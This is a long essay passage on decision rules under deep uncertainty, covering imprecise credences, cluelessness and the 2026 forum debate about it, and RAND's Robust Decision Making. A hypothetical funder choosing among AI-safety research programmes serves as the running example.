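In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. Many of the same people also prefer a bet that pays $100 on black or yellow to one that pays $100 on red or yellow.

No single assignment of credences fits both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, because both of its gambles win on yellow. The two pairs of gambles differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow, so the choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

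A set of probability distributions can explain the popular choices. The probability of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. The lowest chance of winning is then one third for red, zero for black, one third for red or yellow, and two thirds for black or yellow. Someone who picks the gamble with the higher lowest chance in each pair makes both of the popular choices.

Defenders of Savage can call these choices a common mistake. The example shows that people treat known and unknown chances differently, but it doesn't show that they should. The urn is also an easier case than the funder's, because its contents fix the limits of the range, while the funder has no comparable reason to stop at 0.5.

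### Three rules for a set of distributions

Write P for the set and EVₚ(b) for the expected value of bet b under distribution p. Three rules extend expected value to such a set:

- *Worst-case expected value* chooses the bet whose lowest EVₚ(b), over all p in P, is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its axioms in 1989.
- *Maximality* permits a bet unless some other single bet has a higher expected value under every p in P.
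- *E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1974, permits a bet if at least one p in P gives it the highest expected value, or ties it for the highest.

In the running table, each bet's expected value falls linearly as the credence in hidden misalignment rises, so the funder can get most of the information they need by calculating expected values at the two ends of the credence range.

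| Bet | Expected value at 0.1 | Expected value at 0.5 | Worst-case expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: detecting hidden goals | 52.9 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| B: finding and fixing visible failures | 72.3 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| C: security and incident response | 68.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| D: institutions that keep people in charge | 65.6 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

Worst-case expected value selects C. Maximality excludes A and D because B and C each beat both of them throughout the range. It permits both B and C, since B leads by about 4 points at the low end and C leads by about 2 at the high end. E-admissibility also permits only B and C, because B has the highest expected value when the credence in hidden misalignment is below 0.36 and C has the highest above 0.36.

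If the funder could not rule out any distribution, the set would include, for each threat model, a distribution that gives it probability 1. Worst-case expected value would then become maximin and pick A. If the set contained only one distribution, all three rules would give the same answer as expected value.

Between these extremes, the result depends heavily on where the range stops. For this range, worst-case expected value depends only on the top. It selects B if the top is below 0.36, C if it is between 0.36 and about 0.64, and A if it is higher. Evidence that raised the bottom from 0.1 to 0.4 would not change this choice, but it would make both other rules exclude B.

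Maximality can permit a bet that E-admissibility excludes. Suppose the funder adds bet F, with payoffs of 25, 86 and 54. Its expected value is 69.1 at the bottom of the range, which is higher than C's, and 49.5 at the top, which is higher than B's. Neither B nor C beats F under every distribution, so maximality permits it. But at every credence in the range, either B or C has a higher expected value than F, so E-admissibility excludes it.

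If the funder can divide the money and each programme's payoff is proportional to its share, the disagreement disappears. Putting half in B and half in C scores 25, 87.5 and 55. This split dominates F, so maximality excludes F too. The rules therefore differ mainly when programmes can't be partly funded.

### Why a small improvement does not settle the choice

A rule that permits both B and C does not treat them as equally good. Suppose a partner offers help that raises each of C's payoffs by 1 point. If the funder had been indifferent, this would make C the better bet. Under maximality, B still leads by about 3 points at the bottom of the range, so the funder may choose either. C would need a bonus of a little over 4 points to beat B under every distribution.

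Philosophers call this *insensitivity to mild sweetening*. DiGiovanni, whose work started much of the recent debate on the subject, illustrates it with extra signatures on an open letter for a pause in AI development. He notes that people often study the parts of a question they can make progress on, and concludes that their findings may leave the choice as open as before if the answer also depends on parts they can't resolve.

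Insensitivity to mild sweetening seems reasonable for B and C, where the remaining disagreement is about something specific. It becomes troubling when the range of expected values is so wide that no realistic improvement could settle the choice.

### Cluelessness about long-run effects

The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that this may be our situation when we care about all the consequences of our acts. She distinguished two cases. An example of the first is helping someone across a road, which delays traffic and so may affect who meets whom and which children are later born. Those effects could be enormous, but we have no more reason to expect them to be good than bad, so it seems fair to ignore them. In the second case, which she calls *complex cluelessness*, we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh those reasons against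 each other.

Malaria prevention is the usual example. Bed nets save children's lives and may also change how fast a population grows. A larger population could strain natural resources, reduce the number of wild animals, speed up invention or alter the risk of extinction. Andreas Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Nets do better under some reasonable ways of weighing the long-run effects but not under others, so maximality permits a donor to give to either.

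The standard response is to estimate every effect as well as possible and choose the act that is best on average. Lewis (2023) reports in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Greaves calls this the "sceptical response" and allows that it may be correct, while Mogensen suggests that it is naive. Both philosophers explore imprecise credences as an alternative.

The conclusion that we have no reason to prefer nets depends on the decision rule as well as the credences. It requires both wide ranges and a rule that prefers one charity only if every distribution in the set favours it. Worst-case expected value would still rank the two charities, by their least favourable estimates.

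### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In a 2025 series of posts, DiGiovanni adds that people have not conceived of many of the relevant consequences and know most of the others only as rough descriptions. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers a vast number of different futures, some much worse than others. There are many ways to assign exact values to such a description, and no good reason to pick one. If some of these assignments favour one strategy and others favour its rival, maximality does not rank the two. DiGiovanni thinks this is true of essentially any two strategies, even if one of them is doing nothing, for someone who cares impartially about everyone who will ever live.

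Suppose the funder in the running example gives a credence of just 5 percent to something nobody has thought of and shrinks the other credences in proportion. If each bet's payoff in that case could be anything from 0 to 100, all four bets become permissible. At the top of the range, A trails C by about 4 points, but if A scored 100 in the unknown case and the rest scored 0, that case would add 5 points to A's total and put it first. A similar calculation makes D permissible.

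A funder could object that unknown effects can be assumed to cancel out on average. Michael Dickens defended this assumption in 2026 by comparing unknown effects to two hidden piles of weights. He would be surprised if the piles weighed exactly the same, but he would not expect either pile in particular to be heavier.

DiGiovanni (2026) rejects this assumption in *Cluelessness*, a summary of his argument. He argues that discovering a new consequence should change our views about those we haven't yet discovered, which breaks the symmetry. One commenter on *Cluelessness* called this great news because it implies that we have some information. DiGiovanni replies that we don't know how to use it. People tend to notice possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the known possibilities may be a biased sample, and nobody knows the direction of the bias.

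He applies the argument to AI control, which means safeguards that stop an AI from causing harm even if it has bad goals. His model multiplies the change in the probability of each long-run future by the value of that future and adds up the results. In one case, a takeover by misaligned AI has a value of 0.1, a future that benevolent humans control has 0.6, and a catch-all for other futures has −0.2. Control work lowers the chance of takeover by 0.2 percentage points. If all of that probability moves to benevolent human control, the work is worth:

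(−0.002 × 0.1) + (0.002 × 0.6) = +0.001

If only a fifth of it does and the rest moves to the catch-all, the work is worth:

(−0.002 × 0.1) + (0.0004 × 0.6) + (0.0016 × −0.2) ≈ −0.0003

DiGiovanni calls these inputs wild guesses. They show that control work could do more harm than good even if it achieved its aim, but they aren't evidence that the second estimate is reasonable. A critic could accept his method and still deny that avoiding a takeover would so often lead to something worse.

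His argument also has less force for a funder who only wants to avoid catastrophe than for one who wants to improve the whole future. Both need to know whether a programme will prevent a takeover, but the second must also know how much better the future would be without one, perhaps over millions of years.

### Are the ranges really that wide?

Greaves and William MacAskill made this kind of objection in 2021. They accepted that credences might be imprecise but doubted that this would undermine the case for working on AI risk. In their view, no reasonable set contains a distribution under which that work saves as few as one life per $100,000. If so, the work is worth a great deal under every distribution in the set, and maximality can recommend it.

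DiGiovanni replies that Greaves and MacAskill underestimate how easily work to reduce AI risk could backfire. Safety research might speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or draw people away from better projects. Greaves and MacAskill can't answer him by pointing to the size of the future, because a larger future magnifies the possible harm as much as the benefit. They need evidence about whether the work helps or harms overall. Such evidence is easier to find for some kinds of work than others, and a claim about AI risk reduction in general may be too broad to assess.

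Sceptics of cluelessness often argue that people give up too soon. Someone can always say that thousands of considerations point each way, but may list only a handful when pressed. A funder who makes a serious list might find that most are minor, which would narrow the range of credences. DiGiovanni's argument concerns the considerations that remain unlisted, so a good list weakens it but doesn't fully answer it.

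### Do ranges throw away information?

Forecasting research offers another reason to use exact numbers. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues rounded a large collection of geopolitical forecasts into a few broad categories, such as "likely" and "unlikely". The rounded forecasts were less accurate than the originals. Lewis argues that skilled forecasters do better than chance when they give exact estimates on murky questions, and that similar thinking should produce useful guesses about which actions are better.

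In the running table, a funder whose best guess is 0.2 would give up 2.5 points of expected value by choosing C over B. If the guess contained real information, that loss would be a drawback of using the range.

But a range differs from a rounded number. Rounding 0.2 and 0.35 to the same category erases a difference the forecaster could detect, while imprecise credences are for cases where the person can't detect one. New evidence still changes every distribution in the set. DiGiovanni adds that nobody has tested forecasters on the far future, so we have to judge how well their skill carries over, and that judgement may itself be imprecise.

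Dickens sees no clear boundary here. Predictability declines gradually from dice to next year's politics to the far future, and people make successful guesses about politics without a theory of why they succeed. He also argues that unknown possibilities affect ordinary choices, since we eat sandwiches without being able to list everything they might do to us. DiGiovanni answers that we understand roughly how sandwiches work and have eaten many without harm.

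His answer works for sandwiches but is weaker for politics, where events are often new in some important way. Dickens's spectrum doesn't show that a best guess is useful at every point on it. A weather forecaster's accuracy can decline gradually from good at three days to poor at ten. The funder's question is closer to the middle of the spectrum, because tests on current models provide some evidence about hidden goals but no forecaster has a record of predicting AI catastrophes.

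A broader reply draws on *fallibilism*, the view that we can reasonably hold beliefs that might be wrong. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares worries about cluelessness with radical scepticism about whether the outside world exists. If we kept only the conclusions that a determined sceptic would accept, we would have almost no beliefs. This is a fair warning against demanding proof, but it does not help a funder judge whether 0.2 is better supported than 0.35, and DiGiovanni's point is that the evidence may favour neither.

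### Elga's argument for sharp probabilities

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people should have exact credences, because imprecise ones can lead them to refuse free money. Suppose your credence in some claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. You receive two offers, one straight after the other:

1. You lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false.
2. You win $15 if the claim is true and lose $10 if it is false.

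Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But the first offer's expected value runs from +$12.50 to −$5, and the second's from −$7.50 to +$10. If you consider them one at a time, maximality permits you to refuse each, even if you know that both are coming. With a single credence, at least one offer always has a positive expected value, so you would never refuse both.

DiGiovanni answers that people should compare whole plans and exclude any plan that is worse than another under every distribution. Refusing both offers is $5 worse than accepting both, so maximality excludes it at the start. But after you refuse the first offer, maximality no longer requires you to accept the second. It still permits you to accept, but you have to remember the plan and stick to it, which takes discipline that someone with a single credence does not need.

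*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a comment from the 2026 debate, notes that new evidence can widen a range of credences, which philosophers call *dilation*, and that some people with imprecise credences would pay to avoid free information. The funder could also be willing to pay to avoid it.

Suppose the funder can choose between a certain $40 and a gamble that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The funder prefers the gamble, which has an expected value of $50. Then someone who knows the truth offers to tell the funder whether the coin "matches" the threat model, meaning that it landed heads and hidden misalignment is true, or it landed tails and hidden misalignment is false. If the funder hears that they match, their credence in heads becomes equal to their credence in hidden misalignment, which is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. The gamble's worst-case expected value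 drops to $10, so a funder who uses worst-case expected value switches to the $40. If the funder hears that they don't match, their credence in heads is between 0.5 and 0.9, and they keep the gamble.

Evaluated before the announcement, this course of action has a worst-case value of $45. The worst case is a credence of 0.5 in hidden misalignment, which gives an even chance of taking $40 or keeping a gamble worth $50. The funder would therefore pay up to $5 not to hear the announcement. Maximality does not force this result, because it permits the funder to keep the gamble in either case.

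These examples are stronger objections to the rules than to imprecise beliefs themselves. A person may have no evidence that favours one number in a range and still find it convenient to act as if they had a precise credence. Elga's case gives a reason to choose consistently, but it doesn't determine which credence to use.

### The 2026 contest

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, and in August it published a selection of them. EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the published entries, including Dickens's defence of acting on a best guess. Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026) reports that 76 essays were submitted. The judges were Mogensen, the researcher Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself. They said that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds,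 and they withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000. All three had already written about cluelessness, so they knew the subject but were hardly neutral.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that under maximality a single distribution can prevent a preference for one option over another, even if it favors the second only slightly and all the others strongly favor the first. If the top of the funder's range were 0.37, for example, C would lead B by less than 0.2 points at the top and trail it by about 4 at the bottom, but C would still be permissible. If the top were 0.35, C would be excluded. The funder can't distinguish 0.35 from 0.37, so the difference should not matter so much.

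Vinding proposes that one option can be better than another to a degree. One formula he offers for comparing two options takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values, subtracts one midpoint from the other, and divides by the sum of half the width of each range. For B and C, this gives:

(60.69 − 59.75) / (11.63 + 8.50) ≈ 0.05

A score of 1 would be a full preference for B, so 0.05 is a very slight preference. Vinding keeps maximality's verdict when one option is better under every distribution, so B is still fully better than A.

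In this table, the midpoint of each range is the bet's expected value at a credence of 0.3, so the formula favours B for the same reason a funder with that credence would. Someone who refused to name 0.3 as a best guess may wonder why the midpoint should now determine their choice. Vinding replies that the midpoint minimises the worst-case error, and that his argument doesn't depend on this formula.

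According to Aldred and Tremlett, Mogensen took the concerns about maximality seriously but was unsure how to understand degrees, because maximality answers a yes-or-no question. Clifton worried that the edges of our ranges are too fuzzy for even a graded verdict. He also objected that adding the same background consequences to two options can reverse the formula's ranking. Vinding gave an example of such a reversal, with two options, X and Y, and four distributions:

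| Option | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| X plus background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Y plus background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The background adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options, so the difference between them is the same under every distribution. Yet the formula favours X without the background and Y with it. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, because the total outcome is what matters. The reversal is awkward for a funder, whose ranking of two grants could change because of an event that neither grant affects. Clifton suggested taking the midpoint of the differences instead, which avoids this problem but can produce cycles. Like the formula, it favours B over C.

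In the winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) accepts imprecise credences and argues that they still exclude many options. Some actions, such as bet F, are not best under any distribution. Under standard assumptions, for each such action there is a mixture of other actions that does better under every distribution. Thornley recommends choosing an action that is uniquely best under at least one distribution, which leaves B and C in the table.

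In practice, such actions are hard to identify without writing down the whole set. Thornley proposed a test that compares an action with close variants of it, then conceded in the comments that the test does not work. He had assumed that if an action is never the sole best, and sometimes falls short of the best, some mixture must do at least as well at every credence and better at some. In the running table, an even split between B and C is a counterexample. It ties for best at a credence of 0.36 and falls short at every other credence, but no other split beats it across the range.

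Clifton had a different doubt. An action, such as continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company, might be the best under one distribution and terrible under another. He was reluctant to let such weak support override other moral views.

### Choosing when several bets are permissible

Maximality leaves the funder with B, C and any split between them, and the funder could apply a second rule to choose among these. Levi suggested comparing the worst payoffs of the options that pass his test. B's is 20 and C's is 30, so the funder would choose C. A has a better worst payoff than either, but Levi's test excludes it. If the funder instead broke the tie with a best guess of 0.2 or 0.3, it would choose B, so the choice of second rule matters as much as the choice of first.

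A funder can also choose for other kinds of reasons. DiGiovanni stresses that his argument applies to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values, and leaves norms such as honesty and compassion in place. A funder might back C because it would protect particular people from attacks that are already happening, and that reason needn't depend on a claim about the next million years.

*Bracketing* is an attempt to make this precise by basing a decision only on the consequences about which we are not clueless. An anonymous entrant in the contest defended one version, in which we judge whether an act is better or worse for each person and ignore the people for whom we can't tell. Aldred and Tremlett report two doubts from the judges. Mogensen thought the answer could depend on how we identify people who do not yet exist. DiGiovanni expected that the best-motivated versions would often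 fail to guide action, since a donation might clearly help some future people and clearly harm others.

The funder could also wait and learn more, but this would help only if it showed whether the credence in hidden misalignment belongs above or below 0.36. Narrowing the range from 0.1–0.5 to 0.2–0.4 would leave both bets permissible, while narrowing it to 0.1–0.3 would leave only B. Under DiGiovanni's wider argument, it is unclear whether even this research would be good or bad on balance, because it might lead the funder to attempt something worse. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* calls this hard to believe and asks why learning should be worthwhile almost everywhere except in impartial altruism. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum post about his paper, however, worries about saving money for wiser successors, because if we are clueless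 now, they may be too, and with more money they could make larger mistakes.

Switching between bets can waste money. Suppose B and C each need two years of funding to achieve anything. A funder who judged each year's grant separately could pay for the first year of B and then the first year of C, and end up with two unfinished programmes. Each grant would look permissible when made, but under every distribution in the set, the two together are worse than finishing either programme.

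## Robust Decision Making and satisficing

Each rule described so far starts from a finished payoff table. *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), which RAND developed around 2000, is mainly a procedure for building such a table and learning from it. Analysts use a computer model to test policies against many possible futures, sometimes thousands, each of which is a column in the table. They then find the conditions under which each policy fails and try to improve it. A policy is *robust* if it does acceptably across a wide range of futures.

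Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe Robust Decision Making (RDM) as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts normally predict the future and then recommend the best response to it. People may then argue about the prediction instead of the policy, or accept a wrong prediction and choose a policy that fails. In RDM, analysts start with a policy and look for futures in which it would fail. People who disagree about how likely a drought is can still agree about what it would do to a water plan.

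### The steps of an RDM study

An RDM study has six main steps:

1. Analysts build a model that calculates the results of a policy from a set of assumptions, and agree with the people making the decision on what counts as success.
2. They list the policies under consideration.
3. They generate hundreds or thousands of futures. Each future is one combination of values for everything the model treats as uncertain.
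4. They run every policy in every future and record either how well it does or its regret.
5. They search the results for a short description of the futures in which a policy fails.
6. They change the policies or add new ones, and repeat the process.

Analysts can easily see where a bet does badly across three threat models, but they need an algorithm to find the pattern across a thousand futures and dozens of uncertain quantities. The algorithm searches for a small set of simple conditions that cover most of the failures and few of the successes. A longer list of conditions would fit the failures more exactly but would be harder for people to use.

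One of RAND's studies was for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on using much more groundwater and recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original estimate, which happened in about 120 of the futures.

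The failures occurred when rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, the amount of it reaching underground reserves fell by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of these three conditions was missing, the plan generally did fairly well.

RAND then tested a version of the plan in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This version failed in only about 30 futures. The agency adopted it with extra recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which cut the failures to 25. Adding every measure on RAND's list would have prevented nearly all of them but been harder to carry out. The agency could see roughly what each measure would achieve, and it decided how much was worth doing.

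### Carbon taxes and technology subsidies

In 2000, Robalino and Lempert used an early form of RDM to study whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise low-emission technology. Many economists favour a tax because it lets each business find its own cheapest way to cut emissions. A subsidy might still help if businesses are slow to adopt a new technology because few others have tried it.

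The model simulated many energy users choosing between technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The users had different preferences and learned about new technologies by trying them or by asking others who had. Prices could fall as more users switched. Their choices affected economic growth and the climate, which affected later choices.

About 30 inputs to the model were uncertain. As Mogensen and Thorstad explain, the researchers could give some quantities a single value, such as 280 parts per million for carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, but had only a range for others. There were too many combinations to run them all, so a search algorithm selected 1,611 varied ones that were consistent with economic theory and past data. All of them reproduced the history of energy use and growth from 1950 to 2000, but their projections of emissions in the middle of this century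 differed by up to a factor of ten.

Robalino and Lempert compared a tax alone, a subsidy alone, both together and neither. In their model, the government would return the tax to its starting level in a recession and end the subsidy once the technology had either caught on or failed to.

The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the other two options. To choose between them, the researchers focused on the five inputs that mattered most and set the rest to their average values. Four concerned obstacles to adopting new technology, such as how slowly users learned from each other and how much they disliked risk, and the fifth was the damage from climate change.

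The tax alone did best when the obstacles were minor and the climate damage was small. The combination did best in most other cases, and its regret was small where the tax alone was better. The tax alone had fairly large regrets where the combination was better.

The researchers then brought in probabilities without committing to any. They mapped which policy had the higher expected value for each pair of probabilities, one for serious climate damage and one for obstacles slowing adoption. The combination had the higher expected value when both probabilities were moderate or high. Someone with firm credences could use the map to find the better policy, while someone without them could see how much the choice depended on the probabilities. The funder's calculation that C overtakes B when the credence in visible failures falls below 0.4 uses the same method with a single probability.

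As a final check, Robalino and Lempert varied the inputs they had held fixed and searched for futures that would overturn their conclusion. They found none. This makes it less likely that they had left out an important input, but it could not reveal a mistake shared by all the futures. For example, if real businesses choose technologies in a way the model does not allow for, more runs would not show it.

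### What RDM leaves to the people deciding

Lempert and three colleagues wrote in 2006 that "RDM does not determine the best strategy," in a passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote. They said that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to consider. A computer can calculate how many failures an extra recycling plant would prevent in a set of futures, but the agency has to judge whether that is worth the trouble. If the parties also disagree about which futures are likely, any single recommendation will suit some of their views better than others.

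RAND's study of terrorism insurance is a good example of what RDM can contribute without making a recommendation. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to cover part of the losses from very large attacks. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, Congress wanted to know whether the law would cost or save taxpayers money.

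RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of values for 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a major attack. According to Lempert and colleagues, they would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation.

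RAND only had to show that the official estimates relied on a single assumption, which many people found unrealistic. This did not require predicting what Congress would do. Congress renewed the law, and RAND believes its analysis contributed to the debate.

The RAND researchers who developed RDM wrote these accounts, which do not show that it leads to better results than other methods. Lempert and his colleagues have said that this claim needs empirical testing. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet been able to observe the outcomes of long-term policies. Researchers have studied how people use and perceive RDM's tools, but not whether the decisions turned out well decades later. The case for using RDM on long-term problems therefore depends mostly on whether its reasoning is sound.

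### Robust satisficing

RDM does not require any particular decision rule, but its developers often recommend *robust satisficing*. *Satisficing* means choosing a bet that meets a stated standard, and robust satisficing means choosing the bet that meets it across the widest range of futures. In the running table, the funder sets a minimum payoff and counts the threat models under which each bet reaches it.

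With a standard of 65, D passes under visible failures and gradual loss of human influence. B and C pass only under visible failures, and A never passes, so the funder chooses D. Other standards lead to other choices:

| Standard | Passes for A | Passes for B | Passes for C | Passes for D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | A or C |
| 40 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | A |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | B, C or D |
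| 60 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | C or D |
| 65 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | D |
| 75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B, C or D |
| 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |

A, B and D can each win outright, depending on the standard. A funder who already preferred one of them could set the standard at a number that makes it win. C often ties for first but never wins alone.

Some decisions come with a standard, such as the water agency's cost target or a legal limit on pollution. No law or custom sets an acceptable chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe. A funder could reasonably say that 65 percent is far too low, but if the standard were 96 percent, none of the four bets would meet it under any threat model, so they would all tie.

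The rule also ignores how far a bet is above or below the standard. D's payoff under visible failures is exactly 65. If it were 64, D would tie with B and C, although nobody could estimate a payoff that precisely. Under hidden misalignment no bet reaches 65, so that column doesn't affect the choice, even though A is twice as likely as B or D to avoid catastrophe there.

This is an advantage when a threat model really is nearly hopeless. Adding the threat model that switched the maximin choice from A to B, with payoffs of 5 and 6, would not change any choice in the table, because every bet would fail under it. But when the standard is 65, every bet also fails under hidden misalignment, so the rule ignores that threat model too, even though the choice of bet makes a large difference there.

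### Does counting futures smuggle in probabilities?

RDM's supporters often recommend it to people who cannot defend any probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing still relies on probabilities. With a standard of 75, B and C pass under visible failures and D passes under gradual loss of human influence, so all three tie. If the funder splits visible failures into two threat models with the same payoffs, B and C pass twice and D once, so D drops out even though the funder has learned nothing new about AI. Expected value with equal weights had the same problem.

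The two problems are the same because they use the same calculation. If we replace every payoff that meets the standard with 1 and every other payoff with 0, a bet's expected value with equal credences is the number of threat models in which it meets the standard divided by the total number of threat models. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, whose 1972 paper is a starting point for work on robustness, acknowledged this about their own measure.

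Using thousands of futures does not remove the difficulty, because the analysts decide how to generate them. If they include more futures with severe drought, a water plan will fail in a larger share of them. A plan that fails in 120 of 200 futures has a 60 percent chance of failure only if all the futures are equally likely.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial answer for people who count probability distributions instead of futures. Suppose the funder's credence in hidden misalignment ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, as in the examples of imprecise credences, and the funder wants an expected value of at least 60. B meets this standard at every credence up to about 0.31, which is 53 percent of the range. C meets it up to about 0.29, or 49 percent, and the other two bets do worse, so robust satisficing selects B.

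Someone could object that measuring the range this way treats every credence in it as equally likely to be correct, so the funder could average them to get 0.3 and maximise expected value without needing a range. Savage made this objection to putting probabilities on probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that there may be no correct credence in the range. According to the philosopher James Joyce, the right response to vague evidence can be an equally vague belief, which here is the whole range. On this view, the length of part of the range is not the probability that the correct credence lies there.

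Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure that this reply will persuade people. Writers on RDM often say that probabilities are unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also doesn't work for anyone who counts futures, as most RDM studies do, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to avoid in that case. Even where their reply works, it doesn't explain why equal lengths of the range should count equally.

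The funder can sometimes compare bets without counting the threat models under which each one passes. With a standard of 65, D passes under every threat model where B or C passes, and under one more. That stays true however the funder splits the threat models. With a standard of 75, B and D pass under different threat models, so this method does not rank them. Similarly, the finding that a water plan fails when three conditions occur together doesn't depend on how many of the 200 futures contain those conditions. RDM's account of where a policy fails is therefore more reliable than a ranking by the number of futures in which it succeeds.

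### Why settle for good enough?

Someone who wants robustness could look for the option that is best, rather than acceptable, across a wide range of cases. In the 1960s Starr proposed such a rule, the *domain criterion*, which selects the option that is best under the largest share of probability distributions. RDM's developers cite it as an inspiration but usually prefer satisficing.

The economist Herbert Simon's best-known argument for satisficing does not explain this preference. Simon described people who look at options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough, which saves effort when searching takes a lot of work. In robust satisficing, the analysts have already listed the policies and compare them side by side, so stopping early would save nothing.

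The philosopher Michael Slote went further, claiming that it can be reasonable to take a good enough option even when a better one would take no more effort. His example is someone who sells a house for a good price when they could just as easily have got a higher one. Slote's view could allow the funder to choose a dominated bet. For example, a bet with payoffs of 20, 65 and 70 would tie with D at a standard of 65, even though D does equally well under two threat models and 10 points better under the third. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using robust satisficing as a test that a bet has to pass, and then discarding dominated bets.

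Their own argument for satisficing comes from voting theory. It treats each probability distribution in a set as a voter. Under the domain criterion, each voter names only its favourite option, as in most elections. Under robust satisficing, each voter approves every option that meets the standard, and the option with the most approvals wins. Political scientists call this *approval voting*.

When people vote only for their favourite option, similar options can split the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, so the mix wins. If the ballot has two versions of the mix and its supporters divide equally between them, each version gets 30 percent and the tax wins.

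The same can happen to the funder. B has the highest expected value at credences in hidden misalignment from 0.1 to 0.36, which is 65 percent of the range, so the domain criterion selects it. Suppose the team behind B proposes a second version with payoffs of 15, 95 and 54. The new version is best below a credence of about 0.23 (about 33 percent of the range), the original B from there to 0.36 (about 32 percent), and C above that (about 35 percent), so the domain criterion now selects C.

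Robust satisficing with a standard of 60 avoids the switch. The original B still meets the standard over 53 percent of the range, compared with 51 percent for the new version and 49 percent for C. This is an advantage for a grant committee, because anyone can divide a programme into several similar proposals.

### A fixed standard or a limit on regret

The protection against vote-splitting depends on keeping the standard fixed when the list of bets changes. RDM studies often set a limit on regret instead of a minimum payoff. If the funder accepts a regret of 20 or less, C passes under all three threat models, B and D pass under two, and A passes under one, so C wins outright, which it never does under a fixed minimum payoff.

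But this result depends on which other bets are available. Adding the plan to keep AI out of government and business, with payoffs of 20, 20 and 100, would raise C's regret under gradual loss of human influence from 20 to 40. C would then pass under only two threat models and tie with B, D and the new plan, so B and D would become acceptable choices even though their payoffs had not changed.

In a 2003 book, Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended using regret, arguing that decision makers want strategies that will not look foolish later compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding effects like the one in this example is much more important, so they prefer a fixed standard.

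They also argue that a fixed standard suits catastrophic risks better than regret does. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, yet the regret would be zero because no policy could have done better.

This is right about what counts as a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that a fixed standard is better for choosing between policies. If no policy can prevent the disaster, neither a fixed standard nor a limit on regret gives a reason to prefer one policy. If some policies can reduce the danger but none meets the standard, only the limit on regret can distinguish between them. Hidden misalignment is such a case for a funder whose standard is 65.

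Mogensen and Thorstad do not claim to have settled the question. They argue that approval voting is better than voting for one favourite, but there are many other voting methods, and some don't require a standard for what counts as good enough. For example, the funder could compare the bets in pairs, with the winner of each pair being the bet that does better under more threat models. C beats A under visible failures and gradual loss of human influence, B under hidden misalignment and gradual loss of human influence, and D under hidden misalignment and visible failures. A method that selects the bet that wins all its comparisons would choose C, though splitting a threat model could change that result too.

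### Proposals for AI governance

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed RDM study of AI policy. RAND lists water, energy and coastal protection among the areas where it uses the method. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues more broadly for such methods in a period of rapid social and environmental change. According to the abstract, which does not mention AI, predictions can undermine trust when experts are sure to be surprised.

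Others have proposed applying RDM to AI. Some have sketched simulations in which developers, regulators and members of the public each follow their own rules, and have suggested building a shared model that policy institutes could adapt. Sharing a model would reduce costs, but the institutes that relied on it might all make the same mistakes.

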